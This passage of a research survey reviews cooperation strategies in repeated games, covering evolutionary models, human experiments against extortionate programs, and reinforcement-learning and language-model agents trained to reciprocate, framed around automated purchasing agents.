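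### Where the guarantee stops

The proof that CAPRI can't be outscored does not depend on the exact payoffs. Murase and Baek show that it also holds in the stag hunt and in versions of Chicken where mutual cooperation gives the highest total. But in Chicken, never being outscored is poor protection. Suppose both players get 3 if they both yield and 0 if neither does, and if only one yields, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. Yielding guarantees at least 1, but against a bully who never yields, a CAPRI player doesn't yield either, so both get 0.

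The guarantee also applies to averages over an endless game in which later rounds count as much as early ones. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund point out that if later rounds count for less, a rival can never be the first to cooperate, because a constant defector would gain a first-round lead that it never fully gives back. A partner must be willing to cooperate first, so no strategy can then be both a partner and a rival. For patient players the failure is small. If each round has a 99% chance of being followed by another, a constant defector finishes 5 points ahead of tit-for-tat in a game that lasts 100 rounds on average.

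CAPRI can recover when a player makes the wrong move, as long as both players see which move was made. Misreading a move is more damaging. Suppose Bob cooperates but Alice believes he defected. She defects to punish him, which looks unprovoked to Bob, so he punishes her in turn. If both keep following CAPRI's rules, they soon defect in every round, until one of them cooperates by mistake. Murase and Baek argue in a later paper that a similar strategy overcomes misreadings if they are rare enough. Between two purchasing agents, misreadings would often be too common, since neither can easily see whether the other has given honest figures.

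That later paper, Murase and Baek (2021), *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, extends CAPRI to larger groups. Each player can put a token into a common pool, which grows by some factor before everyone shares it equally. With three players, Alice may be unable to tell whether Bob is defecting against Charlie to correct an earlier mistake or to attack him. A friendly rival for n players must therefore remember at least n rounds. Murase and Baek's strategy remembers 2n − 1 rounds and compares how often each player has defected since everyone last cooperated. A player using it defects if someone else has defected more often, and otherwise cooperates.

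When players made a mistake once in 10,000 moves, groups of two, three and four cooperated fully in 99.9%, 99.7% and 97.8% of rounds. Larger groups would struggle to escape mutual defection, because all but one player must cooperate by mistake in the same round. With ten players who each make a mistake 1% of the time, this would happen about once in 10^17 rounds. The proof that no newcomer is favoured also fails for three or more players, although Murase and Baek tested five million random strategies against the three-player version and found none with a better than chance prospect of taking over.

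### Longer memory and a strategy found by learning

A longer memory can also reduce what a partner loses by being generous. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024) study strategies that respond only to the co-player's last n moves. They find that, in the donation game with benefit b and cost c, a strategy that counts the defections in those moves is a partner exactly when it always cooperates if there are none and cooperates with probability at most 1 − kc/(nb) if there are k.

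With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, a player that remembers one move can forgive a defection with probability at most 2/3. A player that remembers two can forgive a single defection with probability 5/6, so about 69% of isolated mistakes go unpunished. After two defections in a row, its limit is again 2/3, but it can be much stricter. If it forgives only 1% of the time after two defections, it loses at most 0.01 per round to a constant defector, while a player that remembers one move has to treat a first defection and a hundredth alike. In simulations by Glynatsi and colleagues, longer memory increased cooperation only when players could respond to the order of the moves, not when they could only count defections.

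In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) used learning instead of proofs or exhaustive search. They trained 49 agents that remembered the previous two rounds. The agents played 20-round games against each other and against 49 "mentors" that used seven fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat and its generous version. An agent's reward depended on its own payoff, with a bonus if it did at least as well as its opponent.

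The training produced a strategy that mostly copies the co-player's last move, like tit-for-tat, but cooperates after two rounds of mutual defection. It also cooperates in the second round of a game if the co-player defected in the first. Su and colleagues added it to a simulated population with 15 other strategies, eight of them zero-determinant, and it took over. The population's final average payoff was 2.938, compared with 2.900 without it. The strategy still dominated when 1% of moves were wrong, but at 5% it shared the population with a version of generous tit-for-tat that forgives 30% of defections.

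Su and colleagues prove that the strategy is a partner in play without errors. It isn't a rival, because a constant defector meets cooperation in every third round and averages 7/3, while the learned strategy gets 2/3. These are the same payoffs as with generous tit-for-tat at its limit of 1/3. The strategy also lacks CAPRI's way of repairing mistakes. After the opening rounds, a slip sets two copies alternating, as with tit-for-tat, and only another slip can stop them. They do escape from mutual defection on their own, so in a very long game with rare slips they would average 2.75, more than tit-for-tat's 2.25 but less than the 3 that two CAPRI players approach.

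## What populations settle on: evolutionary models and experiments with people

Even if a strategy is proven to be friendly and unbeatable, players may never adopt it. Companies, for example, copy competitors who do well and drop practices that lose money, so the practices that become common in a market depend on how they spread and on what newcomers try. Evolutionary game theory models how common a strategy becomes in such a population, not how well it protects the player who uses it. A strategy can spread even though its users lose to some of the players they meet.

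### Why rare mistakes favour the safer equilibrium

In the stag hunt, stag is the better choice only if the other hunter is more than 3/4 likely to choose it. Hare is better if the other hunter is equally likely to choose either action, so both choosing hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium.

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which the more successful action spreads, but some players keep switching actions at random. In games like the stag hunt, this random switching leads the population to the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run, even if everyone prefers the other one.

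A small example shows why. Ten hunters each choose stag or hare, whichever would have done best against last season's mix of choices, but each slips and does the opposite 1% of the time. They keep hunting stag as long as at least eight of the ten did so last season. Three slips in the same season are enough to end stag hunting, which happens about once in 8,800 seasons. Once everyone hunts hare, bringing stag back takes eight slips in the same season, which happens about once in 200 trillion seasons. Economists call an equilibrium stochastically stable if a population keeps spending a substantial share of its time there however rare slips become. In this example, only hare hunting meets this definition. Peyton Young's model from the same year, in which players see only part of the record of past play, makes the same prediction, according to *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008).

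None of the hunters in this story is hostile. Those who hunt hare still get their security level of 3 and lose only the extra point they would have earned from stag.

The prediction may take a very long time to come true. With 100 hunters, stag hunting ends only if 26 of them slip in the same season, and the average wait for that is more than 10^28 seasons. A large population in which everyone meets everyone would in practice stay wherever it started. The prediction also depends on slips being equally likely in both equilibria. *Coalitional stochastic stability* cites a theorem by James Bergin and Barton Lipman that suitable error rates can select any stable state. If the ten hunters slip once in 1,000 choices while hunting stag but once in ten while hunting hare, they spend about three-quarters of their time hunting stag.

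### When hunters can copy, move or talk

Small neighbourhoods make stag hunting easier to displace if hunters choose the best reply to their neighbours. In a ring of 100 hunters, suppose each hunts in turn with the two next to them. A hunter with one neighbour on hare averages 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so switches to hare. If two adjacent hunters slip to hare in the same season, each gives the other a reason to continue. The hunters on either side join them a season later, and hare keeps spreading until everyone hunts it. Two such slips occur about once in 100 seasons, whereas the 26 slips needed in the mixed population occur less than once in 10^28 seasons. The shape of the network doesn't change the long-run result. According to *Building Stable Conventions*, everyone choosing the risk-dominant action, which here is hare, is stochastically stable on any network if players give best replies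 and all slips are equally likely.

The result can change if hunters imitate instead of calculating. Suppose each hunter in the ring compares their own earnings with those of the two hunters on each side, then copies whoever earned the most. Three adjacent stag hunters are then enough to convert everyone. The one in the middle averages 4, more than any hare hunter, so the nearest hare hunters on both sides switch to stag. A pair of hare hunters among stag hunters disappears for the same reason. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) surveys models of this kind and others in which players choose where to live or whom to deal with.

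Moving between villages can spread stag hunting without anyone having to persuade a whole village to change at once. If one village hunts stag and another hunts hare, a hare hunter who moves to the stag village and adopts its custom gets 4 instead of 3, so the better custom grows by attracting people. If the stag village has no room, the two customs can exist side by side.

Communication works in a similar way. In a village of hare hunters, a few newcomers could raise a flag, hunt stag with anyone else who raises one, and hunt hare with everyone else. They get 4 from each other and 3 from the rest, so the practice spreads. A hare hunter gains nothing by raising the flag dishonestly, since hare yields 3 whatever the partner does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector who copied such a signal would get 5 from everyone who believed it. Signals that are easy to fake can therefore overcome a lack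 of confidence between players, but they don't protect a cooperator from exploitation.

### People who slide to the bottom

People can reach the safe outcome much faster than the models with rare mistakes suggest. In the best-known experiment on this, which John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published in 1990, groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort level from 1 to 7. A student's pay was 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. Each student got $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 got only 10 cents.

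This is a stag hunt with more players and more choices, and any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. About a third of the students chose 7 in the first round. By the fourth round, at least one student in every group was choosing 1, and the lowest choice stayed at 1 through the tenth and final round. When students played the same game with a fixed partner, most pairs reached 7.

Group size matters because one cautious member spoils the result for everybody. Suppose each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is worthwhile only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above 50%. A single partner therefore has to be more than 50% likely to choose 7, while 14 partners who decide independently each have to be more than 95% likely to do so. Nobody in these groups could gain at anyone else's expense, so a purchasing consortium with 15 honest members could fail in the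 same way.

### Generosity in large populations

Results from models of the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be more hopeful, even though players face greed as well as fear. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) study populations whose members use zero-determinant strategies, which tie the two players' long-run payoffs together. Everyone in a population of N starts with the same strategy, and occasionally one player tries another. They call a strategy robust if no newcomer has more than a 1/N chance of taking over, which is the chance it would have by luck.

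A generous strategy ensures that a co-player who departs from full cooperation loses something too, though less than the generous player does. Let x be the amount by which the newcomer's average falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff, and y the generous player's shortfall. If payoffs have only a weak influence on whom players copy, the generous strategy is robust exactly when

x ≥ y(N + 1)/(2N − 1).

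In a population of three, the newcomer must lose at least 80% as much as the generous player. This minimum falls to 58% in a population of ten and 51% in a population of 100, and it approaches 50% as the population grows. The generous strategy in the previous section always has twice its co-player's shortfall, so the co-player loses only 50% as much. The strategy is therefore slightly too generous for any finite population.

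The formula reflects two effects of defecting. A newcomer who defects earns less than the residents earn from each other, but it also lowers the payoffs of the residents it meets, which helps it by comparison. This second effect is weaker in a large population, where each resident seldom meets the newcomer. In a population of two, only the players' relative payoffs matter, so extortion does well. With more than two players, for any extortionate strategy there is a generous one that is more likely than chance to replace it.

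Stewart and Plotkin simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players that started with extortionate strategies. On average, the populations evolved to be generous. In other simulations, newcomers could use any strategy based only on the previous round. All but the very small populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. These strategies are a tiny part of all those available, so the populations weren't necessarily generous most of the time.

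Extortion doesn't last in large populations, but it can help cooperation get started. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) explain that extortioners who meet constant defectors end up defecting, so both earn a payoff of 1 and extortioners can become common by chance. A newcomer who cooperates with them can then earn more than they earn from each other. An extortioner who meets the newcomer earns even more, but in a large population few do. When the researchers excluded extortionate strategies from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size, and large populations hardly ever reached cooperation.

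### How cooperation wears away

Even a robust strategy can disappear by chance. In a population that plays tit-for-tat without mistakes, everyone cooperates, so someone who would cooperate unconditionally earns the same as the others, and selection favors neither strategy. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) prove a general version of this in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*. Once players who remember only the previous round always cooperate after mutual cooperation, selection no longer acts on how they would respond to a defection. The habit of punishing defectors can therefore fade while everyone is still cooperating.

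Suppose a game lasts ten rounds on average. A constant defector gets 5 from tit-for-tat in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average of 1.4, but gets 5 from an unconditional cooperator in every round. If unconditional cooperators make up a share x of the population and the rest play tit-for-tat, the defector averages 1.4 + 3.6x, which exceeds the cooperators' 3 when x is above 4/9. Defectors could not have invaded the original population, but they can spread after unconditional cooperators have replaced enough tit-for-tat players. Researchers call this an indirect invasion.

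Constant defection has the same weakness. In a population of defectors, a player who defects in the first round and then copies its co-player also defects throughout, so it can spread by chance. Once such players make up more than about a tenth of the population, a newcomer can profit by cooperating for two rounds and copying after that. It loses the first round with them but gets 3 in every later one, for an average of 2.7.

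To be evolutionarily stable, a strategy must do better than every rare newcomer. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no strategy can do this without randomising. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) goes further, proving that if the game is likely enough to continue, some harmless newcomer can always drift into a population in equilibrium and give another strategy an advantage.

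*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes simulations that put no limit on the complexity of strategies. Periods of cooperation and defection alternated. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the moves from one equilibrium to another in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000. García and van Veelen argue that more sophisticated strategies wouldn't end the cycle, because the theorem covers every strategy. How much of the time a population cooperates depends more on which new strategies its members tend to try than on how sophisticated those strategies are.

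Occasional mistakes can stop the drift, because they reveal how players respond to defection. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) shows that when players always have some chance of erring, a strategy can be stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. A modified tit-for-tat meets this condition. Constant defection does too, so mistakes can also keep a population at the bad equilibrium. CAPRI, the friendly rival from the previous section, also limits the drift, because it exploits unconditional cooperators after a mistake.

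Companies therefore have reason to test now and then whether their purchasing agents still respond to bad behaviour, since years of smooth trading provide no evidence either way.

### People against extortionate programs

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested whether people give in to an extortioner as Press and Dyson's simulated learners did. Sixty biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, worth 10 cents each. Steady cooperation was the best policy against all four programs. The students were told only that they would meet an opponent for many rounds, according to a later analysis of the data, *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*.

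The extortionate programs outscored the students they faced, as the theory predicts, but scored lower than the generous programs. The strongly extortionate program averaged 1.92 points per round, the mildly extortionate one 2.08, the mildly generous one 2.35, and the strongly generous one 2.37. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds with extortionate programs and 68% with generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing generous programs.

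Students lost money by resisting extortion. Those who played the strongly extortionate program earned an average of €7.65 from the game, when steady cooperation would have earned them roughly €11.40. On average, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost 0.11 points per round and reduced the program's score by 0.29. The ratio of these losses is similar to that in experiments where people can pay to punish each other.

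Students learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and rewarded cooperation about as strongly. So a lack of time to work out that cooperation was in their interest probably doesn't explain why they cooperated less with the other programs. More than half of the participants also said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* tested both explanations in a larger experiment, with 256 students at Zhejiang University. It used the same points as the German experiment and the same strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs. Half of the students played for 60 rounds and half for 500. Within each half, the researchers told some students that they faced a computer program and told the others only that they had a fixed opponent.

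| Rounds | Did students know they faced a program? | Program with the higher average |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Generous |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference |
| 500 | No | Generous, by a wider margin |
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate, by 2.94 to 2.26 |

In the one setting where extortion won, students' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the 3 points that mutual cooperation yields. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the study, reports that students averaged 1.70 points against the extortioner and 2.75 against the generous program. Students facing the extortioner stayed above the security level of 1 but got much less than a fair share.

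Playing longer isn't enough to make people give in to the extortioner. Students who played 500 rounds without knowing what they faced cooperated with it less and less. Knowing they faced a program wasn't enough in 60 rounds either, probably because its random replies make its rule hard to discover in that time. But knowledge did change how people responded to defection. In the German experiment, students cooperated only 22% of the time after an opponent had defected, compared with 61% after the extortioner defected in the long game against a known machine. Refusing to cooperate might teach a person to behave differently, but it can't change a fixed program's strategy, and people may also expect less fairness from a machine.

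The generous program earned less in the long game (2.26) than in Germany (2.37). Some people kept defecting against it, although they would have earned more by cooperating. Against a constant defector, the program averages only 0.69, which is below its security level.

### Prizes and the power to leave

Stakes matter as well as time and knowledge. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, paired 102 students for 49 rounds, again with 10 cents a point. In some pairs, one randomly chosen player could win €10 by finishing at least 10% ahead of the other; in the rest, either player could win it. The prize was almost as much as the average player earned from the whole game in the control group, which played without it.

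| | No prize | One player can win | Either player can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| Rounds in which a player cooperated | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds in which both defected | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Average points per round | 2.31 | 1.89 | 1.90 |

Ten of the 18 players who alone could win the prize did so. Their partners often defected in protest, but players who used extortion-like strategies did not become more cooperative as the game went on. They earned less from the game itself than people in generous pairs without a prize, and came out ahead only because of the €10. A prize for beating the co-player makes rivalry worthwhile even when it wastes most of the joint gain. A company would create the same incentive by rewarding its purchasing agent for getting a better deal than the other side rather than for saving money.

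Becks and Milinski classified players as extortionate partly because they finished at least 10% ahead, so the behaviour they measured only roughly matches extortion as defined in the theory. The change in cooperation was measured across all pairs, so it doesn't depend on that classification. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021), which reports another experiment between people, found that attempts at extortion succeed only in games where extortion is part of an equilibrium, and that in other games they destroy cooperation.

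Extortion also pays when one side has more power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of each group could replace a co-player. Of these 29 players, 13 turned to extortion. They averaged 27.1 cents per round, while those who didn't extort averaged 22.1. The extortioners' co-players got only 16.1 cents, but they cooperated at least as often as other co-players because the threat of replacement gave them much less reason to refuse.

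People sometimes prefer to be represented by an extortioner. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes an experiment in which groups elected representatives to decide how much each group would contribute to a common target. Voters favoured representatives who held back some of their own group's contribution and got the other groups to make up the shortfall.

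If both sides can leave, an extortioner may lose future partners. Becks and Milinski asked their students how much they wanted to play with the same partner again, on a scale from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Generous players received an average rating of 2.0 from their partners, and extortioners who alone could win the prize received 5.1. But a bad reputation doesn't harm an extortioner whose partner has no alternative. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* raises the possibility that firms will use extortionate programs on their customers, and concludes that people facing such a program can't avoid extortion unless they can leave the game.

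## Experiments with agents that learn by reinforcement

Researchers wrote the rules for the extortionate programs that students faced, but most artificial agents learn their behaviour in training. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and the training algorithm makes an action more likely if it earned more than usual and less likely if it earned less. Two purchasing agents trained this way usually end up in mutual defection unless the designers change what the agents learn from, although they could in principle learn tit-for-tat.

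### Why independent learners defect

Suppose two untrained agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each cooperates at random half the time. An agent then averages 1.5 in the rounds where it cooperates and 3 in the rounds where it defects. Cooperating doesn't raise its later payoffs, because the partner's random moves don't depend on its earlier ones. Training therefore makes both agents defect more, and against a partner that mostly defects, defecting is still better. Reciprocity would make cooperation worthwhile, but an agent benefits from rewarding or punishing its partner only if the partner learns from it, and ordinary algorithms treat the partner as a fixed part of the environment.

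In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of such learners 50 times. In their version of the game, each player receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the cooperator −3. The learners averaged −1.98, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection.

One remedy is to reward each agent for the pair's total payoff. With the usual payoffs, cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the partner defects, so both agents learn to always cooperate. This leaves them with no protection against exploitation in any of the four senses.

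### Switching between two trained policies

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) gave one agent two policies, a cooperative one trained on the players' summed rewards and a selfish one trained on the agent's own reward. Their method is approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which Stastny and colleagues later tried in bargaining games. The agent starts with the cooperative policy. When its partner makes a move that this policy would not have made, the agent simulates how the game would continue with and without that move to estimate what the partner gained, and adds the gain to a running total. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then returns to cooperation.

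One of the test games was Coins, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

| Agent | Score with its own copy | Loss when facing a selfish agent | What a partner gains by always cooperating instead of playing selfishly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish policy | 2 | 0 | −58 |
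| Cooperative policy | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | 16 | 33 |

The loss is measured against what a selfish agent gets when paired with another selfish agent. The switching agent was the only one whose partner did better by cooperating. The agent had to judge its partner by payoffs rather than moves. A version that switched to permanent selfishness at the first unexpected move scored only 2 when paired with a copy of itself, because it treated harmless variations as defection.

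The method has to estimate the partner's rewards, and it assumes that there is only one way to cooperate, which the norm-adaptive agents do not. It also resumes cooperation after each punishment regardless of what the partner did during it, so a constant defector could exploit it infinitely often in an endless game. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment harsher than the last to counter this.

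### Shaping how a partner learns

LOLA, the method of Foerster and colleagues, has no built-in cooperative policy. An ordinary learner changes its strategy to raise its payoff against the partner's current strategy, whereas a LOLA agent changes its strategy to raise its payoff after the partner's next learning step. Its update therefore has an extra term, the product of the partner's strategy's effect on the agent's payoff and the agent's strategy's effect on the partner's learning. This term strengthens reciprocity, because if the agent becomes more likely to cooperate after the partner cooperates than after the partner defects, the partner's next step will be towards cooperation, which benefits the agent.

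Pairs of LOLA agents that could read each other's exact strategies and payoffs learned tit-for-tat about 81% of the time and averaged a payoff of −1.06. In a coin game, LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, but only about 60% of the time when they had to infer their partner's strategy from its moves.

LOLA also assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) tested LOLA in a version of Chicken where a crash gives each driver −100. Two LOLA agents averaged −86 because both kept going straight.

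Lu and colleagues developed a shaping method that looks much further ahead, treating the other agent's whole course of learning as one long game in which each move is a choice of strategy for the next episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, this shaper averaged −0.51 against an ordinary learner, which averaged −2.14. The shaper played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between extortion and plain defection faster than the learner could adjust. The learner's average was below its security level of −2, whereas Press and Dyson's extortion leaves a co-player who responds sensibly above that level. Against an opponent that always found its best reply immediately, the method settled on a strategy very close to Press and Dyson's. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) also reports extortion-like behaviour in a coin game.

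Yet the same method, with the same selfish objective, averaged −1.01 when playing a copy of itself and played roughly tit-for-tat. It had trained first against ordinary learners, then increasingly against copies of itself. Whether shaping leads to extortion or cooperation therefore depends on whether the partner can also shape, and on the shaper's payoffs. In one experiment, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) changed those payoffs so that mutual cooperation was the shaper's best outcome, and every run ended in mutual cooperation.

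### Language models in three social dilemmas

Language models start with habits of cooperation picked up from people, so they might do better than small networks starting from nothing. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three two-player games of ten rounds each. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, but with its moves relabelled A and B to make the models less likely to recognise it.

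In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 apiece to a player, and both players see all the values. They ask for quantities at the same time. If together they ask for more than there is, each gets a share in proportion to its request. If both always ask for everything, they average 82.5 per round. If each item goes to whoever values it more, with ties split equally, they average 127.5.

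The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and conversation. Each player gets a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other player values each at 1. The players send each other one message and then ask for coins. Honest players who leave all the coins to whoever has the winning hand average 50, compared with 27.5 for players who always ask for all ten.

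A player who asks for everything gets at least half, so 82.5 and 27.5 are also the security levels of the two splitting games. A player can limit its partner to these payoffs by asking for everything, just as it can by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding each for its own payoff. All of them ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became greedier with training. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

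### How Advantage Alignment works

To prevent this, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a shaping algorithm first developed for small networks. An action's advantage is the amount by which it raises a player's expected payoff above the average at that point. Ordinary training changes the probability of an action in round t in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

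A¹ₜ + βγ × A²ₜ × (γA¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²A¹ₜ₋₂ + …).

A²ₜ is the partner's advantage in the same round, so it is positive if the action helped the partner. The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done so far, with more weight on recent rounds because the discount factor γ is below 1. The parameter β sets the strength of the extra term, which favours actions that help the partner if the agent has been doing well and actions that hurt the partner if the agent has been doing badly.

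The two random players from the start of this section each average 2.25 overall, so cooperating has an advantage of −0.75 for the agent and, on average, +1.75 for its partner. The agent's advantage from the previous round averaged +1.75 if the partner cooperated in that round and −1.75 if it defected. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the extra term is about +1.24 after cooperation and −1.24 after defection. Cooperating therefore has a total weight of +0.49 after the partner cooperates and −1.99 after it defects, which pushes the agent towards tit-for-tat. With β below about 0.3, the agent would learn to defect in both cases. Piche and colleagues observed a different problem in training when β was too large. Agents could increase the extra term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

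Advantages are hard to estimate in conversations. Developers often estimate them by comparing several answers to the same prompt, but here the prompt includes everything said so far and differs in almost every game. Piche and colleagues instead ran groups of games from the same random seed, so that every game in a group had the same hands or item values. They compared each game's payoff from a given round onwards with the average of the other games in its group. Differences within a group then reflect how the agents played rather than the hands or values they were given.

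The researchers also kept a buffer of earlier versions of the agent and used them as opponents in half of the training games. This stops an agent from adapting only to its latest self. The table shows average scores between copies of the agent when the researchers removed one component at a time, with three training runs per variant.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
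|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.38 | 41.34 |
| No buffer of past opponents | 2.84 | 82.72 | 42.12 |
| No group baseline | 2.96 | 108.27 | 26.96 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.45 | 29.04 |

Only the Advantage Alignment term was needed in every game. The buffer mattered in Split No-Comm, and the baseline mattered in Trust-and-Split, where luck with the hands makes payoffs noisier.

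### Cooperation and safety compared

The main comparison used eight training runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Split No-Comm, the greedy and fully cooperative agents followed hand-written rules. In Trust-and-Split, ordinary training produced the greedy agents, and training on summed rewards produced the cooperative ones. The score of 127.5 is calculated from the rules of the game.

| Agent | Split No-Comm, with its own kind | Split No-Comm, against a greedy agent | Trust-and-Split, with its own kind | Trust-and-Split, against a greedy agent |
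|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 82.5 | 82.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Fully cooperative | 127.5 | 68.3 | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 109.8 | 82.0 | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Fully cooperative agents fell well below the security level against greedy ones, who got 141.7 and 50.6. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment fell only 0.5 and 1.3 points per round short of it. The greedy agents still scored slightly more than the trained agents, with 86.5 and 30.0, but they would have earned much more by cooperating. The trained agents also exploited unconditional cooperators, averaging 134 to the cooperators' 102.7 in Split No-Comm. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

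The averages for Advantage Alignment hide the fact that two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in greedy play, so the other six must have averaged about 46 in self-play. Training Olmo, a model from another family, with the same settings failed in all three runs, and the model's output became malformed. The scores between Advantage Alignment agents come from self-play, and separately trained agents might have learned different ways to divide the hats.

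Training also requires the partner's advantages, and hence its rewards, although the finished agent doesn't observe them. A company could avoid exchanging this information with a real partner by training its agent against copies in a simulated negotiation, but it would have to guess the real partner's payoffs. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the update to larger groups by adding a term for each of the other agents, so training each agent requires the advantages of all the others.

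### Learning about the partner during the game

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) avoids using the partner's rewards even in training. The agent estimates how an outcome affects its partner by calculating what it would earn in the partner's position. This requires the two roles to be broadly alike, though their payoffs need not be identical. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with only this cooperative policy averaged 0.7 against an ordinary learner, which averaged 3.7. Morri and colleagues then let the agent switch temporarily to a hostile policy whenever its earnings fell too far below what it would have earned with a cooperative partner. The ordinary learner then learned to cooperate, and the pair's total reached 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two ordinary learners.

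Switching was less useful in a game where two players pick apples and somebody has to clean a river so that more apples grow. Punishment does little to help players divide up work. The pair's total averaged 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the purely cooperative one, though the results varied too much between runs to rank the two agents firmly.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that a partner's ability to adapt within a game can itself lead to cooperation. The researchers trained small networks that remember the whole game so far and can adjust to a partner during its 100 rounds without further training. Players scored 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 2 and a lone cooperator −1. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half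 against simple strategies with random cooperation probabilities, without being told which kind of partner it had. The networks learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the simple strategies or told the networks which kind of partner they had, the networks learned mutual defection instead.

Weis and colleagues explain this by training the agents in stages. A network trained only against the simple strategies learned to work out its partner's strategy and play the best reply. The researchers froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned extortion, because it could lead the frozen one into cooperating on unequal terms. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative.

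Unlike Press and Dyson's extortioners, which never change their rule, these networks also adapt to their partner. Because the best reply to an extortioner is to cooperate more, each network leads the other to cooperate more, and further training reinforces the change. The result was less reliable with a more standard training algorithm, where some pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation but later fell back into mutual defection.

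Vulnerability to extortion can therefore push learners towards cooperation, but only when both sides are vulnerable, so it is a poor safeguard against a partner who isn't. With the standard algorithm, the extortioner averaged about 1.25 against the frozen network, more than the 1 it could have earned from mutual cooperation.

### Testing agents with trained exploiters

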